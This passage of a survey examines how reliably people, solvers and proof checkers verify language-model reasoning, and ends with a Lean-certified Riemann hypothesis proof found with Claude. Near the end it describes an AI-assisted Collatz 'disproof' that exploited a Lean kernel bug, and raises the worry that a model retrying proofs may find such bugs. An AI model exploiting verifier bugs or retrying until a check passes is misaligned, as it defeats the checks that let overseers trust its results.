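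The other part used 50 clean solutions. The checker was given a wrong answer, which another model had produced for the same question, and told it was correct. It flagged solutions 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new cases it blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. The checker produced these mistakes to account for an answer it had been told was wrong.

Stronger checkers were no less likely to be misled by a false answer key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no key, but 19% when it had a false key that matched their answers.

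This behavior isn't irrational, because if the key is reliable, a solution that contradicts it must contain an error. But a user who believes an answer because the key gives it, and then believes it more because a checker with the same key approved the steps, has counted the same evidence twice. Keys can also be wrong. When the researchers looked closely at 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they judged 16 of the official answers to be incorrect or physically defective.

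People may well do the same with their own expectations in place of a key, since Park and colleagues' participants mostly trusted the system when they agreed with its verdict. A sensible precaution is to judge the steps before looking at anything that shows what the answer should be. The checkers located errors slightly better when they committed to a judgment before seeing the true key than when they had the key from the start (42% against 38%). Seeing the key still biased their revisions. Of the solutions they had first passed, they then flagged 94% of those with wrong answers, but only 18% of those with a right answer and a false step.

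### Gaps in proofs

A proof problem gives the conclusion in advance, so a model's answer can only be judged by its steps. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 such problems, from middle school to undergraduate level, and gave them to ten models. The share of fully correct proofs ranged from 14% for OpenAI's o1 and an early DeepSeek-R1 to 59.5% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are now out of date, but the paper's list of errors is less so, because it describes ways an argument can fail regardless of who writes it.

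The list has ten kinds of error, and four of them dominated in every model:

- *Logic violation*: a step breaks a rule. For example, a proof goes from *a* < *b* and *c* < *d* to *a* − *c* < *b* − *d*. With 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, this gives 1 < −3.
- *Hidden assumption*: a step uses a theorem whose conditions nobody has established, such as differentiating a function known only to be continuous.
- *Vague argument*: the proof calls something obvious in place of showing it, for example that a series converges because its terms get smaller. The terms of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … get smaller, but the sum grows without limit.
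- *Incomplete proof*: an essential part is missing, such as one direction of an "if and only if".

Only the logic violation always produces a false statement. With the other three errors, every line may be true and the proof may still fail because something is missing. A reader who looks for the first false step will miss these errors, and the labelling rules for the physics solutions are designed to accept most of them. Gaps were also what Park and colleagues' participants missed most often. Anyone who wants a guarantee therefore has to check what each step needs from the earlier ones and whether they establish it.

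The frequencies of the four kinds are less certain than the kinds themselves, because a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the proofs, including its own. Guo and colleagues compared its pass-or-fail verdicts with human ones on 240 proofs and found them highly consistent. Where they differed, Gemini was usually too strict. It would call a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even if the proof applied it correctly, so the share of incomplete proofs is probably too high.

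Telling a model to look out for such errors in its own work helped little. With the best of three reflection prompts, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 37.0% to 37.5%, and ByteDance's Doubao went from 24.5% to 29.0%.

### How the layout affects human readers

Some layouts of the same reasoning might make errors easier for people to see. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six layouts of GPT-5's solutions to school arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. They planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, had to say which step was wrong, if any.

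| Layout | Preferred it overall | False alarms on correct versions | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several chains, with the level of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

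Participants preferred the plan layout but performed best with plain steps. They most often said the subproblem layout helped them evaluate critically, but they also raised the most false alarms with it.

There are too few false alarms to rank the layouts by how often they occurred. Each participant did the error task on one problem, so no layout got more than 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty versions. A rate of 7.7% would correspond to 2 false alarms in 26 judgements, and 20.8% to 5 in 24. The difference in error detection between plain steps (95.5%) and the plan (57.1%) is harder to attribute to chance. Comparisons involving the subproblems and the template aren't quite even, because only those two layouts had errors planted in the factual questions.

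The 95.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often people find errors in plain steps. Each participant saw the same problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without, so anyone who noticed that two versions disagreed had a strong hint. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, whereas the flawed physics solutions typically had ten or more, and none of the planted errors was a gap in the reasoning.

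Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the answer, which bears on the last part of the checking procedure, judging what the conclusion depends on. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for the most common chain, even though all these solutions were short and had right answers. If readers can't agree on which step matters most in a four-step solution, their judgement that an error is harmless is somewhat suspect.

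*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports a test of three ways to lay out the reasoning of four models. Eighteen graduate students read it as a debate, as twelve separate attempts with a vote count, or as two paths through a graph, one for the majority's answer and one for the minority's. Comprehension was 79% for the debate and 82% for each of the other layouts. The difference was not significant, but the test could only have detected a large difference because each student had just two questions per layout.

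### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Most users read an explanation and decide whether to accept the answer, without going through the steps to find the first error. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this decision with university students in science and engineering and got opposite results for two kinds of problem.

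Their first two experiments used visual puzzles in which the solver works out the missing panel of a pattern. In one, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same after the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

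The other experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each group a different kind of help. The researchers chose puzzles on which the AI was right six times out of ten. They measured how often students rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one. Students did this 16.2% of the time when they read a language model's explanation, and 37.5% of the time when they saw the AI's probabilities for all the options.

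An earlier version of the paper treated this difference as significant and called it a "persuasion paradox". The August 2026 revision dropped both the phrase and the claim. It also excluded from the statistical tests a policy that accepted the AI's answer when its probabilities were decisive and otherwise kept the student's. That policy reused the answers of students who had seen the probabilities, so it wasn't a separate group of people. In the revised analysis, the differences in recovery between the groups of students just miss significance (p = 0.055). The pattern may be real, but 20 students per group are too few to establish it.

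The third experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 80 students and again an AI that was right six times out of ten. This time the explanations helped a great deal:

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right AI answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
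| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who read the model's explanation did better than the AI alone. They also corrected more of its wrong answers, which suggests that the explanations did more than persuade them, since persuasion alone would have led them to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. It is unclear how firm the result for corrections is, because the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and corrections, presumably through a copying error. These students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

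The contrast may arise because a reader can check an explanation of a verbal argument against the text of the question, but has to turn a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes first. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, but point out that their experiments can't isolate its effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions, so their quality may have differed too. The AI was also wrong far more often than a user of a current model would expect, which probably kept the students wary.

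Explanations can do harm with verbal material too. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with the help of an AI. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right (73% of cases) and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The sample is much larger than those of Cohen and colleagues, though students may be easier to sway than experienced doctors.

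The reader's prior knowledge also seems to matter. Palod and colleagues chose exam problems that most of their participants couldn't solve, and a raw trace raised the share of correct judgements only from 53.8% to 60.4%. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer did as well as the trace. Participants who were familiar with a problem benefited most from the trace or its summary, while those who doubted they could solve it did best with the two-sided explanation.

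## Checking the steps by machine

Human readers miss gaps in an argument more often than other faults, and telling a model to look for gaps in its own proofs helped little. Logic software catches every gap because it accepts a step only if the step follows from what came before. But the software works on formulas, so a person or a program has to translate the model's sentences first.

In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) define what such software should check. They treat a reasoning step as a *selection* (some statements) paired with an *inference* (a new statement drawn from them). A trace is a *context* of given statements followed by a sequence of steps. It is *connected* if every selected statement either comes from the context or is the inference of an earlier step. It is *valid* if it is connected and every inference logically follows from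 its selection.

In the dosing example, the context contains the rule (15 mg per kilogram per day, in three equal doses) and the patient's weight of 70 kg. In the first step, the model selects both and infers 1,050 mg a day. In the next, it selects the rule and this total and infers 350 mg per dose. The trace is connected because each step uses only statements from the context or an earlier step. It would not be connected if the model had also relied on the drug having no daily maximum, since that claim appears in neither. A valid trace can still start from a false context or stop before reaching an answer.

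Creswell and Shanahan built a system that produces connected traces by design. One language model selects premises by citing numbered sentences, so it can't invent one. Another draws the inference without access to the question, so it can't aim for an expected answer. This makes correct inferences more likely but, as Creswell and Shanahan point out, doesn't guarantee them. Later systems leave the correctness of the inferences to a logic program.

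### Translating the steps into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, combine a language model with Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. To test whether a formula follows from others, the solver adds the formula's negation to them. If they can't all be true together, the formula follows. VeriCoT keeps a growing set of established formulas and takes the steps of a trace in order:

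1. *Translate the step.* The language model writes the step as a formula. If it still fails after several attempts, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
2. *Test for contradiction.* If the established formulas imply that the new one is false, the step is a contradiction.
3. *Test for entailment.* If the established formulas imply the new one, VeriCoT adds it to them and moves on.
4. *Supply missing premises.* Otherwise the language model looks for premises in the question, in any documents supplied with it, or in common sense, and translates them too. VeriCoT discards premises that contradict the established formulas. If the remaining ones don't close the gap, the step is *ungrounded*.

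A language model can then check whether the source text supports the added premises attributed to it, and whether the added common-sense premises are acceptable.

Suppose the trace for the 70 kg patient has three steps, and *p* stands for the patient.

The first step is that the patient weighs 70 kg, written as weight(*p*) = 70. Nothing has been established yet for this to follow from, but the language model finds the same statement in the question and adds it as a premise.

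The second step is that the patient needs 1,050 mg a day, or daily(*p*) = 1,050. This doesn't follow from the weight alone, so the language model adds the dosing rule. Say it translates the rule as one that holds up to the drug's daily maximum, if there is one:

15 × weight(*x*) ≤ max → daily(*x*) = 15 × weight(*x*), for every patient *x*

The step still doesn't follow. The solver can make all the premises true and the step false by setting both the maximum and the patient's daily total to 1,000 mg. The step needs another premise, max ≥ 1,050, meaning that any daily maximum is at least 1,050 mg. The question doesn't mention a maximum, so this premise can only come from common sense. If the judge accepts it, the step passes, but the user can now see the premise on a list. If an earlier step had cited a maximum of 1,000 mg from the drug's label, the new premise would contradict it, and the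 second step would be ungrounded.

The third step, dose(*p*) = 350, follows once the language model has added from the question that three doses make up the daily total.

The maximum appeared only because the translation of the rule allowed for one. If the language model had written daily(*x*) = 15 × weight(*x*) for every patient, the second step would have followed with no missing premise. The user would then have had to read the premise list and notice that the rule has an exception. VeriCoT can also supply a premise that just repeats the step, as it did for the patient's weight. That is harmless if the statement is in the question, but otherwise the only check on it is the judge, which is itself a language model.

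Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for artificial rule puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about tax law (SARA). The last column of this table follows from the rates they report:

| Benchmark | Traces that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
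| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

On the puzzles, a pass is strong evidence that the answer is right, with a likelihood ratio of about 5. On the biomedical questions the ratio is only about 1.2, lower than the average model achieved when checking physics solutions just by reading them. Failing the check on those questions is weak evidence about the answer, because most traces that failed still had a right answer. The most common reason for failure was an ungrounded step.

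A pass is also weaker evidence about the model's own habits than about its argument. The checking system supplied the premise about the maximum, so the premise doesn't show that the model had taken a maximum into account when it wrote the trace. But the list of premises can still help with the endorsed-pattern reading, because it turns "1,050 mg a day" into a general rule that a user can try on other patients.

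### Checking while the model writes

VeriCoT starts when the trace is complete. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as soon as the model has written it, so that later steps don't build on a bad one. The model has to state which earlier statements the step uses, what background knowledge it relies on, and what it concludes. A language model translates all this for the solver, and the step gets a score:

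score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the assumptions come from the given premises or acceptable common sense and don't contradict one another, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or no translation works, and between 0 and 1 if the solver can't decide. The weight λ sets how much fidelity and verification each count toward the step's score. If that score or the average so far is too low, the model receives a short description of the failure and rewrites the step.

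Hu and colleagues tried this with seven models on eight benchmarks. The share of steps that the solver couldn't verify fell in 52 of the 56 combinations of model and benchmark, but accuracy rose in only 29 and fell in 18. On SARA, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 33% to 11% and its accuracy rose from 60% to 73%. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, its share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. For Gemini 2.5 on SARA, the share of unverified steps rose from 55% to 68%, while accuracy was almost unchanged.

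The mismatch probably arises because LogicTrack uses the solver's approval both to select steps and to score them. Each retry gives a faulty step another chance to pass. If a faulty version of a step has a 10% chance of passing, and attempts are independent, at least one of five faulty versions passes 41% of the time. VeriCoT's results are similar. When Feng and colleagues let the model revise traces that had failed, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. Anyone who relies on a solver's approval should therefore ask how many attempts came before it.

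### How much of an argument a prover confirms

A trace can also pass in part. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) had five models decide whether a hypothesis was true, false or uncertain given some premises. Each model wrote its argument as a list of derivations and named the premises and earlier derivations each one used. A language model translated each derivation separately for the theorem prover Prover9, which tried to prove it from the statements it cited.

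Prover9 confirmed 93% of the derivations. Canoğlu and Qara then compared the accuracy of the models' own verdicts when the prover confirmed the whole argument and when it confirmed only part:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, fully confirmed | Accuracy, partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 87.4% | 78.5% |
| ProofWriter | 91.3% | 65.5% |
| ProverQA (problems with six to nine steps) | 65.3% | 57.1% |

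Full confirmation predicts a better answer on all three benchmarks, and a user can check for it without knowing the right answers. Hard problems may explain part of the difference, since they could cause both wrong verdicts and derivations that are difficult to translate.

On ProverQA, more than a third of the fully confirmed arguments still came with a wrong verdict. On 47.4% of the ProverQA problems that had a definite answer, the models took sound steps but stopped too early and answered "uncertain". Their chains on these problems were about half as long as the successful ones. Such chains can be valid by Creswell and Shanahan's definition, which covers the steps but not the verdict. A user who wants a guarantee of the verdict also needs the prover to derive the answer.

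Whenever a model answered "uncertain", Canoğlu and Qara had the prover try to prove the hypothesis or its negation from the premises and the derivations it had confirmed. This corrected 326 wrong verdicts and turned 19 right ones wrong. When the prover could also use derivations it hadn't confirmed, the number of right verdicts it turned wrong rose to 89.

An unconfirmed derivation may still be correct. Prover9 rejected only 2.8% of the steps that applied modus ponens, but between 21.5% and 28.7% of those that combined several inferences or rephrased something. A rejection can therefore mean that a step was too big or hard to translate, so it makes sense to ask for smaller steps before concluding that the model made a mistake.

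### Scoring steps by sampling

Many steps in ordinary reasoning are likely but not certain, and a solver rejects all of these. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) instead uses an *entailment model*, a language model that reads some premises and a claim and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the premises support the claim. In a long chain, an early error can make later steps look sound to such a model, and the paper's method, ARES, addresses this problem.

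Suppose a trace contains the line "70 × 15 = 1,150 mg a day, so each dose is about 383 mg". The second half follows from the first, so a checker that takes all earlier claims as premises might give it 0.99. ARES goes through the chain many times. In each run, it scores a claim using only the claims it has kept so far, then keeps the new claim with a probability equal to its score. If the entailment model gives the daily total a score of 0.05, ARES drops it in 95% of the runs. Say the score for 383 mg is 0.99 when the wrong total is among the premises and 0.02 when it isn't. The average is then

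0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.07

and ARES flags both claims.

Averaging over every possible combination of kept and dropped claims would be exact, but the number of combinations doubles with each claim. Sampling gives an estimate, and You and colleagues prove how good it is. For a chain with *m* steps, if the number of runs *N* satisfies

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of the exact average.

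The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Each run gives a step a score between 0 and 1, and the runs are independent, so the chance that the average of *N* runs is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The chance that any of the *m* averages is off by more than ε is at most *m* times that bound. Setting this larger bound equal to δ and solving for *N* gives the formula. For ten steps, 265 runs give at least a 90% chance that all ten scores are within 0.1. A hundred steps need only 381 runs, but halving the tolerance to 0.05 takes four times as many.

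This guarantee covers only sampling error. It is relative to the entailment model and the given claims, which ARES doesn't check. If the entailment model gives 0.99 to "the patient needs 1,050 mg a day" because it doesn't account for the maximum, more runs will only estimate that 0.99 more precisely. ARES also doesn't give the probability that the whole chain is correct, which depends on how errors accumulate.

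ARES did best on chains where one error spread to later steps. You et al. built these chains from invented rules and removed one rule, so that every step depending on it became unsound. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged steps that are really errors, averaged here over sound and unsound steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES scored 0.903 and the next best method 0.628. On two sets of more natural reasoning, ARES had almost no advantage. It scored 0.708 on one, against 0.699 for a method that took all earlier steps as premises, and 0.640 on the other, against 0.643 for a model that judged the whole chain at once. ARES can't correct an entailment model that misjudges single steps, and its score on the first of these sets fell to 0.498 with the much smaller Qwen3-4B in that role.

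### When the translation is wrong

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove the translated trace follows from the premises it found, but can't guarantee that the trace itself or those premises are correct. LogicTrack and the system in *Prove What You Can* share this limit. ARES avoids formulas, but it relies on a language model to interpret each sentence, which can go wrong in the same way.

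A bad translation can affect more than one step if it makes the premises contradictory. Every statement follows from contradictory premises, so the prover can prove whatever it tries first. In Canoğlu and Qara's study, the prover replaced "uncertain" with a wrong verdict in 52 cases, and contradictory translations caused 41 of them. In some of these, the premises said "either … or" and meant only one of the two, but the translation allowed both.

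Software catches some translation errors. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each trace in two independent ways and compares the results. If the two translations differ on what a step claims, it attributes the difference to the translation rather than the reasoning. Before this audit, 46.6% of the traces failed the check, and more than half of these failures came from faulty syntax or programs that didn't run. After three rounds of correction, almost no syntax errors remained. The translations could still be wrong, because a program can run without errors and express the wrong claim, and two translations can share a misreading. On 240 traces that people had audited, Cui and colleagues report an F1 of 70.7 out of 100 for telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

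Experts also get translations wrong, even when they take their time. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers, without their proofs, in Lean, a *proof assistant* that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. They reviewed each statement in depth. Audits using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements.

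In another seven cases, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem, for example, gives an upper bound proportional to the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the bound is 0, but the number it bounds is always positive. Mathematicians reading the paper presumably assumed that ℓ was at least 2. In Lean, every assumption must be stated, so a translator has to decide whether to copy the published claim or write the intended one.

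Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of wrong translations by October 2026. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although a statement may need several corrections and one correction may cover several statements.

These rates don't apply directly to a drug dose, which is far easier to express than a theorem from the *Annals*. But 36 of the 50 theorems were among the easiest in the journal to state in Lean, and specialists did the translations. VeriCoT and similar systems translate every step automatically, and usually no expert reads the result.

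### Checking the translation

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find the first error in a proof and tries to ensure that Lean checks the right claim. One danger is that the claim is too broad. If a trace reaches 350 mg through two mistakes that cancel out, a prover used only to check whether 350 mg follows from the rule and the weight will find its own proof and miss both mistakes. FaithSieve therefore splits a proof into small transitions and, for each suspicious one, writes out exactly what has to be true.

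The other danger is that the Lean statement means something else. FaithSieve has a language model compare the Lean statement with the original claim and give it a score:

score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall

The first two parts measure how well the Lean statement preserves the original premises and conclusion. The third covers the statement as a whole, including whether it reverses an implication or is trivial. Suppose the original has two premises, the patient's weight and the usual dosing rule, and the Lean version removes the rule's exceptions. The weight might get 1 and the rule 0.5, an average of 0.75. With 1 for the conclusion and 0.9 for the statement as a whole, the score is √(0.75 × 1) × 0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the score is too low, the system revises the statement. It tries to prove or refute only statements that pass, and it treats a failed attempt as inconclusive.

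Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o's proofs for 350 olympiad problems, in which experts had marked the first error. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict, including the exact position of any error, for 72.3% of the proofs when it only read them and for 81.4% as part of FaithSieve. FaithSieve's figure fell to 60.9% without the small transitions and to 70.9% with looser thresholds for accepting translations. Formal evidence about the wrong claim can therefore make the verdicts less accurate than reading alone.

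The check on translations is unreliable. Two experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements without seeing FaithSieve's verdicts and found 115 accurate and 20 inaccurate. FaithSieve had accepted 105 of the accurate statements, but also 13 of the inaccurate ones, so a pass raises the probability that a statement is accurate only from 85% to 89%. Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with the large drop in accuracy under looser thresholds, though 20 inaccurate statements are too few to measure precisely how often FaithSieve accepts them. In five of the 13 cases, the Lean statement had an added or strengthened assumption. The scoring formula is poorly suited to catching additions because it rates how well each original premise is preserved. An extra premise can lower only the overall part of the score.

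*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a system that compares a mathematical paper with a collection of Lean files meant to formalise it. A language model judges whether a Lean statement matches a result in the paper, and an ordinary program separately checks whether the statement has a complete proof. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so the program searches everything the statement depends on for that word. The language model has no part in this search, so its mistakes can't cause an unproved statement to be marked as proved.

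LeanTrail puts each result in one of five categories:

- *Formalized*: a matching Lean statement with a complete proof.
- *Statement only*: a matching statement whose proof is missing or incomplete.
- *Partial*: a statement that differs from the paper's in some way that matters.
- *Blueprint only*: a match in the project's written plan but not in Lean.
- *Missing*: no match anywhere.

One theorem was in the *Partial* category because its Lean version put two phrases in a different order from the paper. The paper claimed that a single constant works in every case, but the Lean version let the constant vary from case to case. In the same way, "every patient has a safe daily dose" is a much weaker claim than "there is a daily dose that is safe for every patient". A proof of the weaker Lean version would pass every mechanical check.

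On 98 results from three projects, LeanTrail chose the right category 91.8% of the time with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. For someone who wants a guarantee, the reliability of the verdict *Formalized* matters more. That verdict was wrong 17.9% of the time with Gemini and never wrong with GPT-6 Sol. However, with GPT-6 Sol, LeanTrail recognised only about half of the formalised results, because GPT-6 Sol counted harmless differences, such as a rounded threshold, as mismatches. Only seven of the 98 results were formalised, so these rates are imprecise. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm the match before relying on it.

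## Deciding what a certified but unreadable proof licenses

When a paper comes with Lean code, someone has to confirm that the two match. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released Lean code without a paper. It proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open since 1859. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some easily described ones. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

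Alpöge found the proof with Claude. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Alpöge admits in a four-page note that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 520 days to read at a page a minute, eight hours a day, and he decided not to publish it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note's account that Alpöge guided the work to the right setting but Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

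### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge Lean code, especially code written by AI, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks four questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean processes all of it without errors?
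3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a lookalike?
4. Does the proof pass only because of a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks every step?

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in the proof's favour and declared "full confidence" in it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty statement of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A short statement can also depend on long definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions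 of the most exotic groups.

The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect, because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement and was published sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude's argument. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted it, which was useful because specialists got 11 of 50 statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* wrong.

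Compiling is simple in principle but takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he needed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof.

For the third question, the danger is that the code redefines a term, so the final theorem looks right but means something else. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Two independent tools compared this file with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found them identical.

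Another way to cheat is to add an axiom that assumes what the code should prove. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the five main theorems (the hypothesis and four versions of a generalisation) depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026) names them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. None of them is specific to prime numbers. One makes statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same.

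The fourth question became urgent in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in the official kernel. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted it because of a different bug. A single bad proof can exploit bugs in both checkers, so using two gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

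Retries made the solver's approval weaker evidence in LogicTrack, but a correct kernel rejects an invalid proof however often a model tries. If the kernel has a bug, though, a model that keeps trying may find it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent look for such a bug without being asked to, but the worry led him to write con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's kernel and several checkers that other people wrote in other programming languages.

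### A guarantee with almost nothing to endorse

This is the strongest form of the guarantee reading. Factivity holds for the proof because the kernel's rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so readers can accept the conclusion without trusting Alpöge or Claude, or knowing how they found the argument.

No one has to understand the 819,000 lemmas, either. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) point out in *ProofVMM* that once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, people need to audit only the final statement and the definitions it uses. An intermediate lemma may be bizarre or have a misleading name, but it can't make a correctly stated theorem false. Readers of an ordinary trace, by contrast, have to think about what every line means to find a fault like the drug's unmentioned maximum.

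We can learn very little from the proof under the endorsed-pattern reading. Every step in the code follows Lean's rules, but that is true of any Lean proof, so it doesn't show how Claude would approach another problem. The mathematical idea would be the useful pattern to know, but the code has no comments explaining it.

Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the hypothesis using polynomials that have the same root many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated roots. According to the sketch in Alpöge's note, Claude's idea was to imitate repeated roots with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain has length √X.

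This may well be the central idea, but a few lines from a co-author who hasn't mastered the whole argument are weak evidence about what 17 million lines of code do. They also don't show that Claude would think of the same move for a different problem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Axiom extended the method to a wider family of functions within ten days, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalized in Lean. So the method seems to carry over, at least when other people apply it. The Riemann certificate doesn't make it any safer to rely on a new argument from Claude that no kernel has checked.

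### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an unreadable proof lacks something important. They write that mathematicians prize proofs because a proof gives *non-testimonial* reasons to believe its conclusion. In principle, anyone can go through it without taking another person's word. For this to work, people must be able to understand the proof and share it.

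De Toffoli and Duede know that human proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. On the standard explanation, such proofs still establish their conclusions because someone could in principle turn them into complete formal ones. This makes formal proof look like the ideal and the readable version look like a rough draft. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should reconsider this ideal now that AI is generating so many formal proofs, because a machine can check a formal proof that no person understands.

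De Toffoli and Duede are right that nobody can go through the Riemann proof alone. But believing it isn't quite like taking someone's word, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, using any checker they choose or one they wrote themselves. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that mathematicians in practice trust each other's work outside their own fields. Several independent checkers seem better than a few tired referees at keeping out false theorems.

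The natural reply is that truth and understanding are separate goods, and a proof can provide one without the other. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, cares most about truth. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilisation can rely on it. The Riemann proof provides that reliability. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and that assumption is now justified. Volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors, without needing to understand the proof.

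A reader of the certificate is entitled to believe the theorem and whatever follows from it, but not to claim to know why the theorem holds. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Whether to call the code a proof depends partly on what "proof" means. The demand for intelligibility makes most sense for the endorsed-pattern reading, because people can only adopt a form of inference they can follow.

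### Digesting the proof

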